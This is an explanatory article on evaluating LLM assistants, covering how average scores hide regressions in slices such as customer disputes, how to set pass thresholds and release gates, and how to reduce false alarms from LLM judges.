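The new version passes the 85% gate and would also pass a rule against any drop in the score, but customers with a dispute now get a bad answer half the time.

Routine questions and disputes are two slices, or subsets of cases that share a feature such as topic or customer type. The average pass rate across all cases is Σ wᵢpᵢ, where *wᵢ* is slice *i*'s share of the cases and *pᵢ* is its pass rate. The ten-point fall on disputes therefore lowers the average by only 2 points, while the three-point gain on routine questions raises it by 2.4. Similarly, a fault in 0.8% of requests can lower the average by at most 0.8 points.

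Out of every 1,000 questions, the new version answers 24 more routine ones well but fails on 20 more disputes. It is an improvement only if a failed dispute does less than 1.2 times the harm of a failed routine answer, which is unlikely when the dispute is about money.

Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the example of a system with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive type of cancer.

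### When the mix of questions changes

The average also changes with the mix of questions, even when the assistant handles each type as well as before. If the old version keeps its pass rates of 95% and 60% but routine questions grow from 80% to 90% of the traffic, its overall pass rate rises from 88% to 91.5%. If routine questions shrink to 70%, the overall rate falls to 84.5%, just below the threshold.

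A change in the mix of questions can raise the average score even when every slice gets worse. For example, a new version might pass 94% of routine questions and 58% of disputes, both lower than the old version's rates. With a mix of 90% routine questions and 10% disputes, it would average 90.4%, which is 2.4 points higher than the old version's average.

A test suite avoids this only while its cases stay the same. Suppose the support team adds 40 more disputes to its 200 cases because disputes have been causing trouble. The old version's expected score drops from 88% to 83%, and anyone comparing this month's score with last month's will see a regression that never happened. The team can prevent this by calculating the pass rate for each slice and weighting the rates by the same shares every time. It can do the same for live conversations if it monitors them by slice.

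### Gains and losses in the same upgrade

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often gains and losses cancel out in upgrades between the OpenAI models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 900 items from public benchmarks: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad maths problems and 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions. Each model answered each item 50 times, giving 135,000 answers in total.

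With 50 answers per item, Xu and Wu could estimate how often each model got each item right. They counted an item as reliably better or worse after an upgrade if its accuracy changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant, after a correction that limits false discoveries to about 5% of the items flagged. For example, an item that GPT-5.4 got right 45 times out of 50 and GPT-5.5 only 25 times would count as reliably worse.

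To check that luck could not produce such changes, they shuffled the answers between the two models 1,000 times and repeated the whole procedure. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no item qualified. The real comparisons all had items that changed in both directions:

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
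| | Maths | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Maths | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Maths | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The average rose in six of the nine comparisons. A gate based only on the average would have accepted those six upgrades, although 4.4% to 8.3% of the items had become reliably worse. The nine comparisons are not fully independent, since the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol reuses the answers from the other two.

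These percentages are probably higher than most products would see. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many items that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, because an item that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark that they rejected, only 7% of the sampled items were of this kind. A support suite of mostly easy questions would also change less.

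An upgrade can make some answers worse without lowering the score on any slice of the test set. If the losses are scattered over unrelated questions and do no more harm than the gains do good, the average is a fair summary of the upgrade. The losses matter more when they share a topic or when customers rely on the answers that got worse.

Xu and Wu also simulated running each item only once per model by picking one answer per item at random. In 175 cases, the older model was right and the newer one wrong, but only 87 of these were reliable regressions. The single answers missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions in the data. The support team's twelve broken answers came from a single run, so someone should rerun those questions several times with both prompts before blaming the new one.

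### Strict and loose scoring

The size of a regression can depend on how strictly the scorer treats formatting. The benchmark for following instructions has two official scoring programs. The strict one checks the answer exactly as written, while the loose one cleans up some surface formatting before applying the same checks.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but the two differed by only 0.04 points under loose scoring. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from answers that followed the instruction except for some detail of format.

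The relevant score depends on how the answer will be used. If a program reads the refund amount from a fixed place in the reply, the strict score matters more, because an extra line before the amount can break the application. If a customer reads the reply in a chat window, the loose score is closer to what they experience. A team that records both can tell whether a new model is worse at the task or only at formatting, which usually require different fixes.

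### Benchmarks with uneven parts

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single number for how well an average represents the parts of a benchmark. They call it HARMONY, and they calculated it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Their method sorts the questions into groups for which the model makes similar predictions, and measures accuracy in each group. It then gives each group a weight:

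pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

Here *wᵢ* is the group's share of the questions, *aᵢ* is the model's accuracy on that group, μ is the overall accuracy and *b* sets how quickly the weight shrinks as the group's accuracy moves away from μ. The weights are scaled to add up to 1, and HARMONY is their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its maximum. A result near 1 means that many groups of similar size perform close to the average, and a result near 0 means that one group has nearly all the weight.

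Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether low HARMONY values signal a misleading average by removing questions that were very similar to others and recalculating the scores. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with high HARMONY, stayed fairly stable. Accuracy on PubMedQA, which covers medical research and has low HARMONY, shifted substantially and often significantly. The pattern also held when they removed the same share of questions from every benchmark.

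Removing near-duplicates also causes the traffic-mix effect, because it changes each topic's share of the suite. The score changes most when the topics differ most in difficulty. The new mix isn't necessarily better. If a third of a shop's customers ask about late parcels, a suite with many similar questions about late parcels gives the right average.

HARMONY can also stay the same when the gap between groups widens. Uzunoğlu and colleagues set *b* according to how far apart the groups' accuracies are, so a wider gap also makes the measure less sensitive to differences. For the support assistant's two slices, HARMONY is 0.39 in both the old and new versions, even though the gap between routine questions and disputes has grown from 35 points to 48. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend HARMONY as a supplement to results for each group, and the support team would learn more from the two pass rates.

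### Averaging ratings from 1 to 5

Many teams ask people or an LLM judge to rate answers from 1 to 5 and then report the mean. If every answer gets a 4, the mean is 4.0. If three quarters of the answers get a 5 and the rest get a 1, the mean is also 4.0, but a quarter of customers received a useless answer.

The mean also treats every step on the scale as equally large. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 800 financial tasks, uses a rubric for factual correctness in which 1 means completely wrong, 2 major errors, 3 partly correct, 4 mostly correct and 5 fully correct. Moving from 1 to 2 raises the mean as much as moving from 3 to 4, although an answer with major errors may be no more useful than one that is completely wrong. If a new version of the support assistant raised 40 answers from 1 to 2 and lowered 30 from 4 to 3, its mean would go up.

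The best model in FinTrace, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 2.65 for correctness. A model could get that average by being fully correct 41% of the time and completely wrong the rest of the time, or by being partly right on nearly every task. A user could work with the first kind of model if its errors were easy to spot, but would have to correct the second constantly. Publishing the share of answers at each rating would show which is closer. For a gate, the share rated 4 or higher and the share rated 1 are easier to interpret than the mean.

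### Composite scores and requirements that must pass

A composite score, such as Maiorano's weighted average, can hide a failure in one quality behind strengths in others. Suppose the support team scores replies from 0 to 1 on the refund period, clarity, tone and next step. A reply that gets the refund period wrong but is otherwise perfect averages 0.75, while a reply that gets 0.7 on all four averages 0.7. The reply that misinforms the customer therefore ranks higher. Using the lowest of the four scores instead would give the first reply 0 and the second 0.7.

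A judge that gives one overall mark may also let strengths offset an error without showing it. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup. The model reasons that Qatar was the host and that its capital is Dubai, so it answers Dubai. The capital is Doha, but the mark may still be high because the text is fluent and the conclusion follows from the step before it.

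Rules that don't allow such trades are called non-compensatory. Zhang and colleagues tested one for choosing among several candidate answers to a question, which is a different task from deciding on a release. By default, their rule returns the majority answer. The judge's choice can replace it only if that choice appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the majority answer doesn't. If neither appears there, the rule can return a newly worked-out answer that does.

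On 300 questions that require combining facts from several documents, the majority answer was right 46 times, the judge's favourite 47 times and the rule's choice 52 times. On another 30 questions, which the researchers set aside until they had fixed the rule, the counts were 6, 3 and 8. The rule did best on both sets, but the numbers are small, and its lead over the judge could be due to chance. Part of the gain may also come from new answers that the rule could return but the judge could not choose.

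The check is crude. It would reject a correct answer worded differently, and it would accept "Dubai" if any retrieved document mentioned that city.

Zhang and colleagues had first tried training a model with a mixed approach. They scored each step of the reasoning on seven qualities and used the weighted average only if the scores for logic and factual support were both at least 0.5. This did no better than ordinary training. They conclude that adding separate scores back together removes their value. However, the training runs were small and noisy, so a benefit may have gone undetected.

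All-or-nothing rules can also change which model looks best. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks in simulated banks, with eight attempts at each. An attempt could earn partial credit, but failing a mandatory requirement, such as getting approval before making a payment, reduced its score to zero. On the 25 tasks without a simulated colleague to talk to, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.51 to 0.44), but Opus completed more attempts perfectly (42.0% to 38.5%). Both margins are well within the uncertainty, but a team choosing between the two models by these results would pick a different one depending on which measure it used.

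Requiring an answer to pass every criterion makes a good answer more likely to fail, because the scorer has more chances to make a mistake. If a judge correctly passes 97% of good answers on each of six criteria, and its errors are independent, a flawless answer passes all six only 83% of the time, so a perfect support assistant would usually fail the 85% gate.

A sensible compromise is to make a few serious requirements mandatory and average the rest, as Maiorano's gate did with policy violations. For the support assistant, the mandatory requirements might be to state the refund period correctly and to make no promises that the shop's policy rules out.

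### Averaging over repeated attempts

Two assistants can have the same pass rate and differ greatly in how predictable they are. Suppose one always passes 176 of the 200 questions and always fails the other 24, while another passes each question 88% of the time. Both average 88%. If five customers ask the same question, chosen at random from the suite, the chance that all five get a good answer is 88% with the first assistant and 0.88⁵, or 53%, with the second.

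Researchers write the chance that all *k* attempts succeed as pass^k. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which rises with more attempts while pass^k falls. To estimate pass^k for a question that passed *c* times out of *n*, a team calculates the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt passed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

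C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If a question passed six of eight attempts and *k* is 2, the result is C(6, 2)/C(8, 2) = 15/28, or 54%. The team averages the results over all questions.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the measure to an earlier benchmark called τ-bench and says to use it only when one attempt cannot affect the next. For example, if the first attempt issues a refund, the second has to start from a fresh copy of the customer's account.

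A model's average success rate can be much higher than its rate of consistent success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, a difference of 9 points. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks and Kimi-K3 on 17.6%, a difference of 30 points.

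Rupawalla's results on the other 25 banking tasks, in which the model works with a simulated colleague, show how differently models can reach similar averages:

| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed all 8 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 5 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 1 | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 0 | 3 |

Sol was the most consistent, but it also had the most tasks it never completed. Grok completed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, but none every time. Grok's range might be useful if an employee checks each result and can ask for another attempt. A bank that wanted to fully automate a few tasks would do better to start with the five Sol always completed.

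Consistency matters less if each customer asks once and every failure is equally bad, because both 88% assistants fail 12% of customers. But a developer can find the 24 questions the first assistant fails and fix its answers or send those questions to a person, whereas the second assistant could fail on any question.

### When the choice of average makes little difference

FinTrace provides some evidence that we needn't worry too much about how to combine scores. Cao and colleagues scored 13 models on nine measures, including whether a model chose the right tools, avoided repeating itself and reached a correct answer. They converted the scores to a common scale and took the mean. Then they tried leaving out each measure in turn, weighting groups of measures equally, and using the median.

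The same three models ranked highest every time, and each alternative reversed the order of at most one of the 78 pairs of models.

One reason is that the models differed widely, with overall scores from 0.41 to 0.79, and models that did well on one measure usually did well on most of the others. Two versions of a support assistant are normally much closer in score, and one may be better on tone and worse on accuracy. Changing the weights is then more likely to reverse their order.

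Even when the ranking stays the same, the method of combining scores can also change whether a model passes a gate. The top model scored 0.79 with the mean, and 0.83 with either the median or equal weights for the scores from code and from the judge. At a threshold of 0.80, it would have failed with the mean and passed with the other two methods.

All of these methods also let strengths make up for weaknesses. Cao and colleagues calculate that if the top model's score for correctness fell to zero, its mean would drop only from 0.79 to 0.73, which would still rank third out of 13. The real drop would be larger, because wrong answers would also lower the model's score for overall answer quality. Even so, a team that needs correct answers should set a separate minimum for correctness.

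### The cost of looking at slices

Results for slices are less precise than the average because each rests on fewer cases. The support team's suite has 40 disputes. If the true pass rate is 60%, the measured rate would fall between about 45% and 75% in 95% of samples that size, so the team could easily miss a fall to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the team would need about 390 disputes for each version, or fewer if both versions answered the same ones.

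Large score differences on small slices of a benchmark can mean very little. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B beat the larger Qwen3-14B on electromagnetism, 83% to 67%, despite a lower overall score in physics. The slice has six questions, so the smaller model got five right and the larger one four. In Xu and Wu's study, the average score on four military science questions fell by 27.5 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then rose by 16 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered those questions 50 times, so the scores are fairly precise for those four, but they are almost no evidence of how well the models do on military science in general.

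Testing more slices also produces more false alarms. If a team tests ten slices that haven't changed, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Requiring every slice to meet the overall threshold is even stricter. Suppose the 200 cases fall into ten slices of 20, and the assistant's true pass rate is 88% in all of them. The assistant passes the 85% gate on the whole suite 92% of the time, but it scores at least 85% in all ten slices only 9% of the time.

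The support team can limit these problems by choosing a few slices in advance, based on where a bad answer would do the most harm, and giving those slices more cases. If it used 100 routine questions and 100 disputes instead of 160 and 40, the standard error for disputes would fall from 7.7 points to 4.9. The team would have to weight the two pass rates by 80% and 20% to get the overall rate. The standard error of the overall rate would barely change, from 2.1 points to 2.0, because routine questions pass so consistently that the team can measure them well with fewer cases.

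An apparent drop in one of the other slices is still a reason to read the failed answers or write more test questions on that topic, but it shouldn't block a release by itself.

### When an average is the right summary

An average is the right summary when failures cost about the same and the test cases match the mix of questions customers ask. If every failed conversation leads to a phone call that costs the shop $5, and the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month, a pass rate of 88% means 1,200 calls and a monthly bill of $6,000. The bill is the same no matter which questions failed or whether they would fail again.

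If some failures cost more than others, the team can average costs instead of passes. Suppose a failed routine answer costs $5 and a failed dispute costs $50. Over 10,000 conversations, the old version's failures cost $42,000 and the new version's cost $50,800, even though the new version has the higher pass rate. This method requires someone to put a price on a failed dispute. If nobody can do that credibly, for instance because the failure breaks the law, a separate minimum pass rate for that kind of case is easier to defend.

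## Where do pass thresholds come from, and how much does the choice matter?

The support assistant's gate has two thresholds. The first is the score at which an answer passes, and the second is the pass rate required for release, here 85%. The first can matter more, though teams tend to debate the second.

Suppose a judge rates the 200 answers from 1 to 5, and an answer needs at least a 4 to pass:

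| Score | Answers | Pass rate if this is the lowest passing score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 48% |
| 4 | 78 | 87% |
| 3 | 16 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 98% |
| 1 | 4 | 100% |

Requiring a 5 would cut the pass rate from 87% to 48%, and accepting a 3 would raise it to 95%, with no change in the answers. An 85% threshold therefore means little unless the team also states which scores count as passes.

The same cut-off can also have very different effects with different judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares LLMs' marks for student essays with reference marks. With a pass mark of 600 on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the harshest of the cheap judges failed many essays that the reference marks passed, and these made up 56% of all essays. The researchers then shifted that judge's marks to match the reference on 100 essays. This cut the wrongly failed essays to 10% of the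 total, but 16% then passed when they should have failed. Shifting the marks corrects a judge that is too strict overall, but it can't fix disagreements about individual essays.

### Convention, past scores and the previous version

Many thresholds are conventions. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge scores answers from 0 to 10 on several qualities, and an answer passes if it gets at least 6 on each. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96% to 98% of verdicts. But the annotators had to use the same cut-off, so this agreement shows only that the judge applied the rule as people would, not that 6 is the right cut-off.

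Thresholds for the judges themselves are often conventions too. Many evaluators accept a kappa above 0.6 because it counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) objects that the scale comes from behavioral science, where the raters were people, and has no special authority in AI evaluation. Practitioners also use its labels inconsistently. For example, Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, calls a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 "substantial", but that range is "moderate" on the original scale.

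A team can instead set the threshold a little below what the product normally scores. This catches unusual drops, but it doesn't show whether the normal score is good enough for customers. Past scores still help a team judge whether a threshold is realistic. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the testing organisation ETS, point out that nobody would require students to run a mile in three minutes, because judgments about what people should do depend partly on what they can do.

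Comparing each release with the previous version has a different weakness because small losses can add up. If a rule lets each version score one point below the last, quality can fall by ten points over ten releases without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the best earlier version, prevents this.

### Using human labels to set the cut-off

Human labels can show how many errors a given cut-off produces. In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) first ask the people responsible for a product how many errors they can accept. They then use human-labelled answers to find a cut-off that meets this limit, and check it on other labelled answers.

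They tried this on 7,703 answers with human labels for whether the answer contained made-up information. Three software libraries, all using GPT-4o-mini, scored how faithful each answer was to its source text, from 0 to 1. One method lowered the cut-off until a chosen share of the good answers passed:

| Share of good answers that must pass | UpTrain | RAGAS | DeepEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
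| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 97.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off copied from one library to another would therefore behave differently, even though all three are meant to measure the same thing. The cut-offs of 0 are a more serious problem because they pass every answer. The method produced them because the libraries gave some good answers the lowest possible score. If a scorer does this often, no threshold can make it reliable.

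The statistical method mattered too. For UpTrain at the 80% level, the methods gave cut-offs from 0.35 to 0.75, although they didn't all define the 80% in the same way. The cut-offs in the table limit only how many good answers fail. A company that worries more about made-up refund rules should limit how many bad answers pass, then check how many good ones fail as a result.

### The costs of being wrong

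A gate can mistakenly release a version that isn't good enough or block one that is. Raising the threshold makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Zieky and Perie conclude that there is no "true" cut score to discover, because the right one depends on which mistake does more harm. Licensing an unqualified pilot is clearly worse than rejecting a qualified one, but reasonable people disagree about which mistake is worse on a school test.

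If a team can estimate both costs, it can calculate a threshold. Let *R* be the cost of a wrong release, *B* the cost of a wrong block, and *P* the probability that the version is good enough. Releasing has the lower expected cost when (1 − P) × R is less than P × B, which means:

P > R / (R + B)

Suppose a support assistant is good enough if its true pass rate is at least 85%. If the scorer makes no mistakes, and the team considered every true rate equally likely before the test, these are the lowest scores on 200 cases that justify a release:

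| Wrong release costs | Required probability | Lowest score for release |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth as much as a wrong block | 10% | 82% |
| The same as a wrong block | 50% | 85.5% |
| Nine times as much as a wrong block | 90% | 88.5% |

The new prompt's score of 87% gives a probability of about 76%, which would justify a release in the first two cases but not in the third. The first case can arise because blocking a release can also do harm. If the live version tells customers the wrong refund period and the new one fixes it, every day of delay leaves more customers misinformed.

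The calculation is crude because it treats a true rate of 84% as no better than one of 50%, but it does show that the minimum rate a product needs differs from the score it must reach on a test. Yan makes the same distinction with a product whose defect rate must stay below 5%. A test that finds 3% defects in 200 cases isn't enough, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.4%. If the test finds the same 3% in 400 cases, the upper limit falls to 4.7% and the product can be released.

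### How examiners set a pass mark

Exam boards have worked on this problem for decades. One of their most common procedures is Angoff's method, which builds the pass mark from judgments about each question:

1. A panel of experts agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
2. For each question, each expert estimates what percentage of borderline candidates would answer correctly.
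3. The organisers average each expert's estimates over all the questions, and then average the experts' results. This is the provisional pass mark.

*Insights into the Angoff method* describes a common variant in which the experts see one another's estimates and then make a second set, which brings the estimates closer together. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 experts and leave the final pass mark to policymakers, who may adjust it after considering the consequences.

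Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, describe a 120-question exam at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. Ten trained teachers rated the exam, and their individual pass marks ranged from 59% to 81%, with a mean of 69%. The researchers subtracted 4.5 points to allow for measurement error in students' scores, and 52 of the 73 students (71%) passed. Under a different method, which bases the pass mark on the best students' scores, 47 (64%) passed.

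Five LLMs that did the same task as the teachers produced almost the same average, and their pass mark passed and failed exactly the same students as the teachers' did. Each model ran only once, and the models and teachers had all seen the students' past grades, which may have made their estimates more similar.

The weak point is that assessors have to imagine a borderline candidate. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* warns that they may imagine very different people. *Angoff anchor statements* notes that the whole procedure rests on a short instruction to picture someone "minimally acceptable". The teachers in Kassab and colleagues' study were also only moderately good at predicting which questions students would find hard, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual results.

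A support team could adapt the method by asking a few experienced agents and whoever owns the returns policy to imagine an assistant that is only just good enough to release. For each test question, they would estimate how often it should give an acceptable answer. If their estimates average 93% for the 160 routine questions and 80% for the 40 disputes, the release threshold is:

(160 × 0.93 + 40 × 0.80) / 200 = 90.4%

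This ties the threshold to the difficulty of the questions. If the team later adds 40 more disputes, the threshold falls to 88.7% by the same calculation, so the harder suite doesn't make the assistant look worse. The discussion would also reveal questions on which the panel will accept no failures, and the team can make those separate requirements.

The experts' experience carries over less well to LLM assistants, because few people have worked with as many borderline assistants as teachers have borderline students. An LLM can also fail questions that any new employee would get right. The panel should therefore see real answers and pass rates before it sets a threshold.

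### A gate with five thresholds

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* explains its thresholds in unusual detail. Maiorano used the gate for four weeks on an internal assistant for marketing analytics, with a test suite that grew from 59 to 133 questions. It has five measures:

| Measure | Target | Rollback below | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | At least 80% | 56% | 91.5% to 100% |
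| Context kept across a conversation | At least 90% | 63% | Always 100% |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 66.5% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers that cite evidence when they should | At least 80% | 56% | 50% to 100% |
| Response time for the slowest 5% of answers | Under 15 seconds | Not stated | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |

A version that meets every target goes ahead. If any measure falls below 70% of its target, the gate triggers a rollback, and engineers review anything in between. The published pseudocode applies the same rule to response time, even though lower is better. As written, it would reject a version for answering in under 10.5 seconds, so a team that copies it would need to reverse that comparison.

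Most targets came from past performance and judgments about users. For example, earlier tests had shown that people gave up after about 15 seconds. Task success had normally been 92% to 95%, but Maiorano set the target at 80% so that harder new questions would not cause needless rollbacks.

That margin is so wide that a version could pass the gate even if the failure rate rose from 5–8% to 20%. Even a version that failed four tasks in ten would only go to the engineers for review. A 90% success target, or a second rule that compares versions on the questions they share, would catch much smaller losses while still allowing the suite to grow.

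Of the 38 runs, 36 went ahead, none went to review and the first two ended in rollback. In those two runs, only 50% of the answers that needed evidence cited any. Both runs completed all their tasks, so a gate that checked only task success would have passed them.

Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate missing. Removing the evidence measure would have let both bad versions through, while removing the safety measure would have changed no decisions. This shows that it can be worth measuring more than task success, but the test is partly circular because the gate's own evidence threshold defined the two versions as severe failures. They were also consecutive runs with identical evidence scores, so they may have shared a single fault. Because no run came close to the 80% target for task success, the study can't show whether 80% was a good choice.

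### What people thought of the gate's verdicts

Maiorano also sampled 60 individual answers, 20 that the system had failed and 40 that it had passed. Two people and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed them without seeing the system's verdicts. The LLM judge agreed with the system on 63% of the answers, with a kappa of only 0.13.

Maiorano explains that the system and the judge were measuring different things. Of the 20 answers the system failed, 16 were too slow and four had gone to the wrong part of the system or had faulty measurements. These problems don't show in the text of an answer, and the judge accepted 13 of the 20. It also rejected nine of the 40 answers the system had passed, because they were cut off, evasive, in the wrong language or described product features that don't exist.

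The explanation works well for the 13 slow or misdirected answers, but the other nine are failures that a measure of task success should catch. The two people were more lenient than the judge, and their agreement figures imply that they rejected six and four of the same 40 answers. So 10% to 23% of the answers that the system passed were unacceptable, depending on the rater. The sample was not fully random, but if it was roughly typical, the average task success of 98% would correspond to a true rate of about 76% to 88%. An 80% target looks even more lenient when the scorer also misses bad answers.

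### The price of adding conditions

Extra conditions make a gate block more good versions, just as extra criteria make a judge fail more good answers. If five independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of sound versions, the share that fails at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

For the total to stay at 5%, each check could wrongly fail only about 1%. Real checks often wrongly fail the same outputs, which lowers the total, but the total can't be lower than the error rate of the worst check. Zieky and Perie describe the same effect in exams, where the least reliable test largely decides who fails if students must pass every subject separately.

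Rerunning a failed check helps if the failure was random. If the gate blocks a version only after it fails the same check twice, and the two runs are independent, the share of sound versions blocked falls from 23% to about 1%. But a check that catches 80% of bad versions in one run would catch only 64% under this rule.

Another remedy is to let fewer measures block a release. Yan uses only a few guardrails this way and treats the other measures as goals that the team keeps working toward.

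### When failures are rare

Wrong alarms are a bigger problem in production monitoring, because most live answers are good. Suppose 0.1% of answers are bad, and a monitor catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 answers:

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 95 |
| Good | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are right, which gives the monitor a precision of about 9%. On the test suite, where perhaps 12% of the answers are bad, about 93% of the same monitor's flags would be right, so good results before release can overstate how well the monitor will work afterwards.

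Catching every bad answer would leave precision at about 9%, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of good answers instead of 1% would raise it to 49%. A team with too many false alarms should therefore focus on reducing how often its monitor flags good answers.

MagicSchool, the maker of AI tools for schools, did this with 21 LLM judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as a mathematical error or excessive praise. A second model had failed to confirm 94% of the 140,000 failures that the company's judges reported over six months. The company made three changes, as Rohlfs and colleagues describe in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*:

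- **Repeated runs.** Most judges now assess an answer up to three, four or five times, and raise a flag only if every run fails it. They stop at the first pass, so most answers still need only one run.
- **Different models.** The team chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on tone and teaching quality, and GPT-5.4 on mathematics and structure.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many judges now fail an answer only if the problem is unmistakable or affects most of the reply. The rubric for excessive praise used to count three flattering phrases as a failure. It now requires at least five, and the praise must also crowd out the teaching.

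Precision rose from 0.6% to 49% on a synthetic benchmark of 2,482 difficult requests, not on live traffic. Before the changes, 24 of 4,002 flags were correct, and afterwards 43 of 88 were. The team had used the same benchmark to choose its settings, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new cases. The two audits also used different procedures, with fixed rules deciding many of the earlier verdicts.

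The rubrics seem to have mattered most. For three of the judges, going from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40%. Random mistakes would almost never have survived three runs, so the judges must have been repeating many of their mistakes. Running a judge more times doesn't correct mistakes that come from the rubric, such as a criterion that good answers fail.

To check that the softer judges still caught serious problems, the team built a second set of 570 severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each judge. LLMs wrote most of them on request. Commercial models refused to write about subjects such as self-harm, so staff wrote those failures with help from another model. During development, the team used the set to reject a proposed rubric that had passed a reply ignoring a student's signs of distress.

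The final judges caught all 570 failures. But for the judge with only 12 cases, a perfect result is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 74%. The test was also easier because the team kept a case only if people and several LLM judges agreed that it was a failure, which would have excluded failures that LLMs tend to miss.

The set contains no milder failures, which are the ones most at risk from the new rules. If a judge spots a severe failure in 99% of independent runs, five runs will all catch it 95% of the time. If it spots a subtle failure in 70% of runs, all five will catch it only 17% of the time. Yan distrusts failures that strong models write on request, because they tend to be too exaggerated or too subtle, and prefers to collect the natural mistakes of weaker models. MagicSchool had tried sampling real conversations, but true failures were too rare to be useful. A support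 team could combine real and synthetic failures by adding every confirmed customer complaint to its synthetic set.

### Pass or fail, or a graded score?

Some practitioners would avoid the first threshold by asking raters and judges for a pass or a fail. AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) argues that people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose a middle score to avoid a hard decision. According to Yan, managers sometimes ask for graded scores so they can move the threshold later, but none ever has. They end up asking for a recommended cut-off and reporting the pass rate.

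*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, provides some evidence for this view. LLM judges agreed with human verdicts more often when they had two options than when they had a third for partial success, and the agreement score rose from about 0.55 to 0.73. Part of that gain comes from having fewer options, since random guessing would score about 0.33 with three equally common verdicts and 0.50 with two. Some improvement remains after allowing for this.

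Other research favours finer scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which human raters were more consistent on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. In the paper's own experiment, 12 graduate students and six LLMs rated 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the human and LLM averages, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.81 from 0 to 10 and 0.84 from 0 to 100. The ranking of the scales varied between tasks, and the 0-to-10 scale did best for open-ended chatbot answers. The experiment had no pass-or-fail condition, so it doesn't show whether finer scales work better than pass-or-fail ratings.

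Binary verdicts also discard information. The FAQ's claim that graded scores need larger samples to detect a difference holds only if the grades are very noisy. If quality followed a bell curve and raters could measure it well, a pass-or-fail cut that passes 87% of answers would need about two and a half times as many cases as graded scores to detect the same small shift in average quality. Graded scores can also show that many excellent answers have become barely acceptable in a new version, which doesn't change the pass rate.

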